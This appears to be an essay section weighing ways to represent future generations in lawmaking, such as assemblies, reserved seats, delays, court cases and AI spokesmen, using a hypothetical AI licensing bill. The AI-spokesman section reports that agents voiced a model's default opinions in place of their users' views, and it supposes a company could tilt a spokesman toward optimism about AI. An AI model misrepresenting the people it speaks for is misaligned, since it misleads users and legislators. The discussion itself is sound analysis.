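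Sponsors of the 30-day clause would therefore have to estimate how much it adds to the risk of catastrophe. If they put the added risk of extinction at one in 100,000, the expected loss is 82,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive, plus a million of the 100 billion future people in the earlier delay example. If a consultant puts it at one in 10 million, the losses fall to 820 and 10,000. No one can tell from existing data which estimate is right, so the companies wouldn't need to oppose impact statements and could instead pay for the research behind the lower figure. The sponsors would still have to defend a number in public, which they don't have to do now.

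John and MacAskill distinguish "soft" liability, such as embarrassment, from "hard" liability, such as making legislators pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. A premium covering 82,000 deaths would be $574 billion at Shulman and Thornley's lower value of $7 million per life, which is more than legislators could pay. After an extinction, nobody would be left to claim on the policy. Only soft liability seems practical for catastrophic AI risk.

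Impact statements also apply only to proposed laws. If a parliament proposes no law on AI, there is nothing to assess, which benefits companies that want no licensing bill.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A futures assembly would be a permanent citizens' assembly advising the government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill propose 50 to 250 members, chosen at random, who would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They could call experts and set their own agenda. On the licensing bill, they might question engineers and safety testers and then advise parliament to drop the clause. The government could reject the assembly's advice, but John and MacAskill expect that doing so would damage its reputation.

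Random selection removes the lobby's usual means of influence, because there are no candidates to fund. It also makes a large assembly fairly representative of living people. If 60 percent of the public would oppose the clause after hearing the evidence, a majority of the assembly would also oppose it about 90 percent of the time with 50 members, 97 percent with 100 and 99.9 percent with 250. This calculation assumes that people who accept the invitation think like those who decline, and it covers only living people. The members represent future people only because the law requires them to. The Future Design experiments suggest that telling people to represent future generations can change what they choose, at least during a workshop.

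A lobby would probably focus on the witnesses at a citizens' assembly on AI. Most members would know little about testing AI models, so whoever explained it to them would have a lot of influence. The best evidence that governments sometimes listen to such assemblies is Ireland's 100-member assembly, set up in 2016, which led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. But its members could judge much of the abortion question from their own values and experience, which would be less help to members judging a 30-day testing limit.

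Citizens' assemblies have discussed AI, though not specifically on behalf of future people. In early 2024, while Belgium chaired the EU's Council, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to advise on AI in Europe. Negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to change much in it.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes the Recursive Public project, which tried an online method based on vTaiwan, a public consultation system in Taiwan. Participants posted short statements about AI and anonymously marked which of the others' statements they supported. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, summarized and grouped the arguments, and another tool placed similar ones close together on a map. This produced a list of priorities for AI policy.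 The organizers then repeated the process on one of these priorities to produce policy guidelines, which no government was bound to follow.

An online discussion costs less than three weekends of meetings, but it tends to attract people who already care about the subject. If anyone can join, a company can also add supporters by asking its employees to take part, which is much harder when participants are chosen at random.

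### Reserved seats and a second chamber

The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future people. Only members of environmental groups could stand or vote in elections for these seats, because he assumed that such people care about later generations and know about the environment. Ekeli (2016) notes in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations* that Dobson didn't specify how many seats to reserve, and uses 5 or 10 percent as an example.

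With 5 percent, proxies would hold 10 of the 200 seats. If the other 190 members divided as before, about 99 would support the clause and 91 would oppose it, so the proxies could join the opponents and defeat it by 101 votes to 99. If more than 52.6 percent of the ordinary members supported the clause, the proxies' own votes would not be enough to stop it. But they could still trade votes, for example by voting for a road that another member wants in return for her vote against the clause.

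Environmentalists have no special knowledge of AI testing, so a parliament using Dobson's plan for AI would probably turn to AI safety groups. These groups could then offer what Olson called a selective incentive, an extra vote that only members would get, which might help them recruit. AI companies could respond by enrolling their employees in these groups or founding their own. The government would have to decide which groups qualified, and the companies would have good reason to lobby over that decision.

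Dobson's plan also gives some citizens two votes. Dobson replied that they could give up their ordinary vote, but Ekeli objects, more seriously, that the plan names one movement as the voice of future people before the debate has begun. *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) describes his earlier proposal to have all voters fill the reserved seats from parties founded to protect future generations. This treats voters equally, but they might choose these members for the same short-term reasons they choose other members. An AI company could also fund a party that presented fast development as a benefit to future people.

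John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is a second chamber for future generations, with members chosen mainly by lot. Every law would need the approval of both houses, so this chamber could block the clause even if all 200 members of the other house supported it. They call the idea speculative and expect it to take decades or centuries. A parliament that created such a chamber would give up far more power than the Knesset gave its commissioner, a post the Knesset abolished within a decade.

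### Delays and extra votes

Ekeli himself prefers to let a third of ordinary legislators, or 67 of the 200, postpone the final vote on a bill until after the next election, or demand a referendum to be held one to two years later. They would first have to make a plausible case that the bill could seriously harm future people. The burden of proof would then pass to their opponents, who could ask a constitutional court to reject the delay. Ekeli doesn't assume that the minority knows better, but argues that uncertainty calls for extra care when the people affected cannot speak for themselves.

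The 96 opponents of the 30-day clause could easily meet the threshold, and the government might drop the clause to avoid the wait. Legislators may rarely use such a right. In Denmark, a third of parliament can demand a referendum on most bills, for any reason, but has done so only once, in 1963. Majorities may compromise because they know the minority has this power.

Delay works less well for an AI licensing bill than for the decisions Ekeli had in mind. One of his examples is a bill to expand nuclear power, where a delay keeps new plants from being built while people argue about the risk. Delaying the AI licensing bill would let companies go on training models without a licence, so its opponents would have to choose between a weak law now and possibly no law until after an election.

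The AI companies could use the same right. If parliament removed the clause, they would need only 67 allies to delay the stricter bill, but at least 100 to defeat it. Their allies could argue that slow licensing would deprive future people of medicines. Ekeli expects courts to reject strategic delays and voters to punish them, but a judge would find it hard to prove that this argument was insincere. Parliament could limit the right to bills that weaken existing protections. The companies could not then use it against a new licensing law, and the law's supporters could later use it to resist repeal.

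Other reforms would change who elects the 200 members. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, known as Demeny voting after the demographer Paul Demeny, or younger voters could have more votes than older ones. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, is sceptical of age weighting because "one person, one vote" is a rule everyone can recognize, and abandoning it would invite abuse. John and MacAskill think parental votes are promising but want more research.

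In a group of 20 children, their 24 parents and 56 other adults, the parents would normally cast 30 percent of the votes. If they also cast their children's votes, they would have 44 percent. If 60 percent of parents and 45 percent of other adults support a party that opposes the 30-day clause, the children's votes would raise its share from 49.5 to 51.6 percent. That could decide a close election, but parents might equally use their extra votes to get better schools or higher child benefit.

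The case for giving younger people's votes more weight is stronger on AI risk than on most subjects, because a healthy 20-year-old has almost as much reason to wait for a safer system as a society that values future people does. But young people may care more about rent than AI when they vote. A lobby would also advertise to the new electorate, perhaps by promising AI tutors to parents and new jobs to young people.

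### The German climate ruling

Young people can already use the courts. In Germany, nine of them challenged the climate law of December 2019, according to *Historic win for climate constitutional complaint* (2021), a press release from the campaign group Germanwatch, which welcomed the result. The Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, ruled on 24 March 2021. Its *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) explains that the law's targets and the emissions it allowed up to 2030 violated fundamental rights because the law did not specify well enough how emissions would fall from 2031. The court rejected the rest of the complaints.

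The court started from the state's constitutional duty to protect the climate, which leaves Germany only a limited amount of carbon to emit. The 2019 law would have let people emit most of that by 2030. Germany would then have had to cut emissions drastically, and because nearly everything people do causes emissions, those cuts would have restricted many kinds of freedom. The judges said the law would "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030", as quoted by Clean Energy Wire.

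The plaintiffs expected to be alive then, so they could claim that the law already threatened their own freedom. They did not have to sue on behalf of people not yet born, who have no rights that a German court can enforce today. Future people benefited because their interests overlapped with the young plaintiffs' interests. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to change the law. Parliament did so within months and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

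The German climate plaintiffs won on the basis of their later freedom, but the judges did not accept their argument about protecting life. They found that the state had not violated its duty to protect life and physical integrity in the period up to 2030 (Ecologic Institute, 2021). A 20-year-old who sued over the 30-day clause would most obviously appeal to the same duty, arguing that a dangerous model could kill her.

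To copy the successful argument, the 20-year-old would have to show that weak licensing now would force harsh restrictions later. If dangerous models spread widely, for example, a government might have to monitor who owns powerful chips or what people run on their computers. This is possible, but much harder to prove than the climate claim. Scientists could estimate how much more carbon Germany could emit, but nobody can calculate how many risky models a country can safely allow. Germany's constitutional duty to protect the environment also doesn't extend to AI.

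A plaintiff would have a better chance if parliament had set its own limit, such as a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe, and then passed a licensing system that couldn't meet it. The court could then apply that limit instead of inventing a standard. Companies would therefore have reason to keep such a limit out of the law. They could also offer expert evidence in court that the risk is speculative, but campaign money would help them less with judges than with legislators.

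Adding a duty towards future people to a constitution may not be enough. Baumann points out that Germany made animal protection a constitutional goal in 2002, but little changed for animals. The young climate plaintiffs, by contrast, had measurable targets and a specific threat to their own rights.

### AI systems as spokesmen

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, propose that AI systems could represent people who have no voice in a decision, including future generations. They describe four roles, defined by whether a system may speak and whether it may help decide. The last column applies the roles to the licensing bill.

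| Role | May speak | May decide | Use on the licensing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserves time in the debate for long-term effects |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Gives evidence on the 30-day clause |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides the regulator's testing budget by fixed criteria |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues about the clause and casts a vote |

They warn that the last two roles raise difficult questions about moral and legal responsibility. As safeguards, they propose involving experts and affected groups in the system's design, being open about its training data, and making sure users understand how it works. But the affected group here is future people, who can't take part in the design.

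An easier test is whether an AI system can represent someone who is alive and can correct it. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions for them. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with higher scores for more similar opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own, from what they remembered of their users, scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

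This suggests the agents were partly giving the model's usual answer instead of their users' views. A longer record of the user's views did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and agents with similar opinions may still represent their users accurately.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them each week with an action to review. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own system ever revised one. Some may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. An AI spokesman for future people would receive no corrections from them at all.

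Other results are more encouraging. Lazar and Manuali describe an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which an LLM wrote statements to represent people's views on abortion. Eighty-four percent of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But the participants had told the researchers what they thought and could judge the result, which future people cannot do.

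Lazar and Manuali conclude that LLMs should have no part in formal democratic decisions, though they could help people find information and debate it. On that view, an AI system might help a citizen understand a licensing bill but should not vote on it.

An AI company that supplied the AI spokesman would have a clear conflict of interest, because the bill would regulate the company. Without ordering the system to oppose licensing, the company might choose training data or instructions that made it slightly more hopeful about AI, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest forecast. A later update could also change the system's position without any public debate.

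Parliament could ask several companies for spokesmen and compare their answers, but they might all favour a weak licensing law, since it would benefit the whole industry. Low and colleagues also found that agents hosted outside their site gave opinions as similar to one another as the site's own agents did, even though the outside agents probably ran on a wider range of models. A publicly funded system would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but the government would then control the spokesman. In either case, parliament could publish the system's instructions, forbid updates during the debate and let both sides question it. Parliament could also ask the system the same questions about a licence for another dangerous technology, to see whether it was more lenient about AI.

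### Can anyone check a proxy?

Future people cannot elect or remove the proxies who represent them. Philosophy News' *Democracy and Future Generations* describes the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that proxies may therefore use future people to promote their own agenda. The essay also points out that future people will disagree among themselves, so even an honest proxy would have to choose between them.

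Some theorists reply that a proxy can be legitimate if the body she addresses, such as a court, accepts her as a representative. This settles who may speak for future people, but the court could accept someone who is wrong about their interests. Others argue that a proxy can represent people whose interests she shares, as young people partly do with the next generations. This argument is fairly strong for a catastrophe in the next few decades but weaker for harm after today's young people have died. An independent expert might also do what future people would do in her place, but her independence would depend on who has employed her in the past and who pays her now.

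Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to check proxies that Baumann finds promising. Governments would regularly survey people about decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier, and traders could bet now on the results of future surveys. If traders expected people in 2046 to regret the 30-day clause, its opponents could cite the odds. Traders could make money by correcting odds they thought were wrong, an incentive that doesn't exist for correcting a commissioner.

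The market would not account for extinction, however, because nobody would be left to answer the survey or collect the winnings. If the clause had a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and a 95 percent chance of bringing new medicines, traders would bet that people in 2046 would be grateful for it. John and MacAskill's second chamber has a similar flaw. They would set its members' pensions decades later, based on how well the members' decisions turned out, so those who gambled recklessly and got lucky could retire as comfortably as careful ones.

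Baumann also warns that present decisions can shape later opinions. He imagines a world that must permanently choose either a Red or a Blue ideology. People will approve of whichever ideology they were raised under, so their approval cannot show which choice was right. Similarly, if people in 2046 get most of their information from AI systems, the makers of those systems could influence what people say about the AI laws of 2026. Baumann suggests also measuring people's well-being and whether they can form opinions freely.

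### Rival claims to speak for future people

Even proxies who sincerely want the best for future people may disagree about the clause. One might fear a fatal flaw that 30 days of testing would miss, while another might fear the harm from slower progress. In Jones's models, the answer can depend on assumptions such as whether a later generation could adopt a safer version of the same AI.

Ekeli welcomes this kind of disagreement, since his minority right gives people time to argue without deciding who is correct. He also borrows the political theorist Jon Elster's idea that hypocrisy can be useful. A company that wants the clause for its profits has to offer a public reason, which the public can then judge. This works against purely selfish demands, but an AI company can choose from many respectable arguments and has the money to repeat them.

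Ojanen (2019), in the master's thesis *Climate crisis, intergenerational domination and representation of future generations*, would limit what a proxy can claim by aiming to protect future people's freedom to decide for themselves. The debate would then focus more on which choices future people could reverse. Parliament can lengthen a 30-day limit next year, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. This favours caution, though a supporter of faster development can reply that another country's lead might be just as permanent. Proxies can more easily justify measures that help under either forecast, such as making companies keep their test results so that later regulators can learn from them.

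### Comparison of the proposals

The ratings for ease of capture are judgements based on the licensing example, not measurements.

| Proposal | Power over the bill | Accountability | Ease of capture | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research bodies | Advice before the vote | To parliament, which funds them | Medium, since companies employ many experts | Staff valued the US office, but Congress closed it |
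| Posterity impact statements | Sponsors must publish long-term effects | To rival parties and the press | High, since the result depends on a guess about risk | Environmental versions are common, long-term ones are new |
| Futures assemblies | Advice | To public opinion | Low for members, medium for witnesses | Ireland's assembly led to a referendum on another subject |
| Proxy seats | Decisive only in close votes | To members of approved groups | High, since companies can join or found groups | None from practice |
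| Second chamber | Veto | To later members, who may set pensions | Medium, since few people hold great power | None from practice |
| Minority delay | Delay or referendum | To voters and a court | High, since a third of members is enough | Denmark's similar right, used once |
| Age-weighted or parental votes | Indirect, through elections | To voters | Medium, through advertising | Little |
| Court cases | Can force parliament to change a law | To the constitution and higher law | Low | One major German win, on climate |
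| AI spokesmen | Advice or a vote, depending on the role | To whoever controls the system | Very high if an AI company supplies it | Mixed results with living users |
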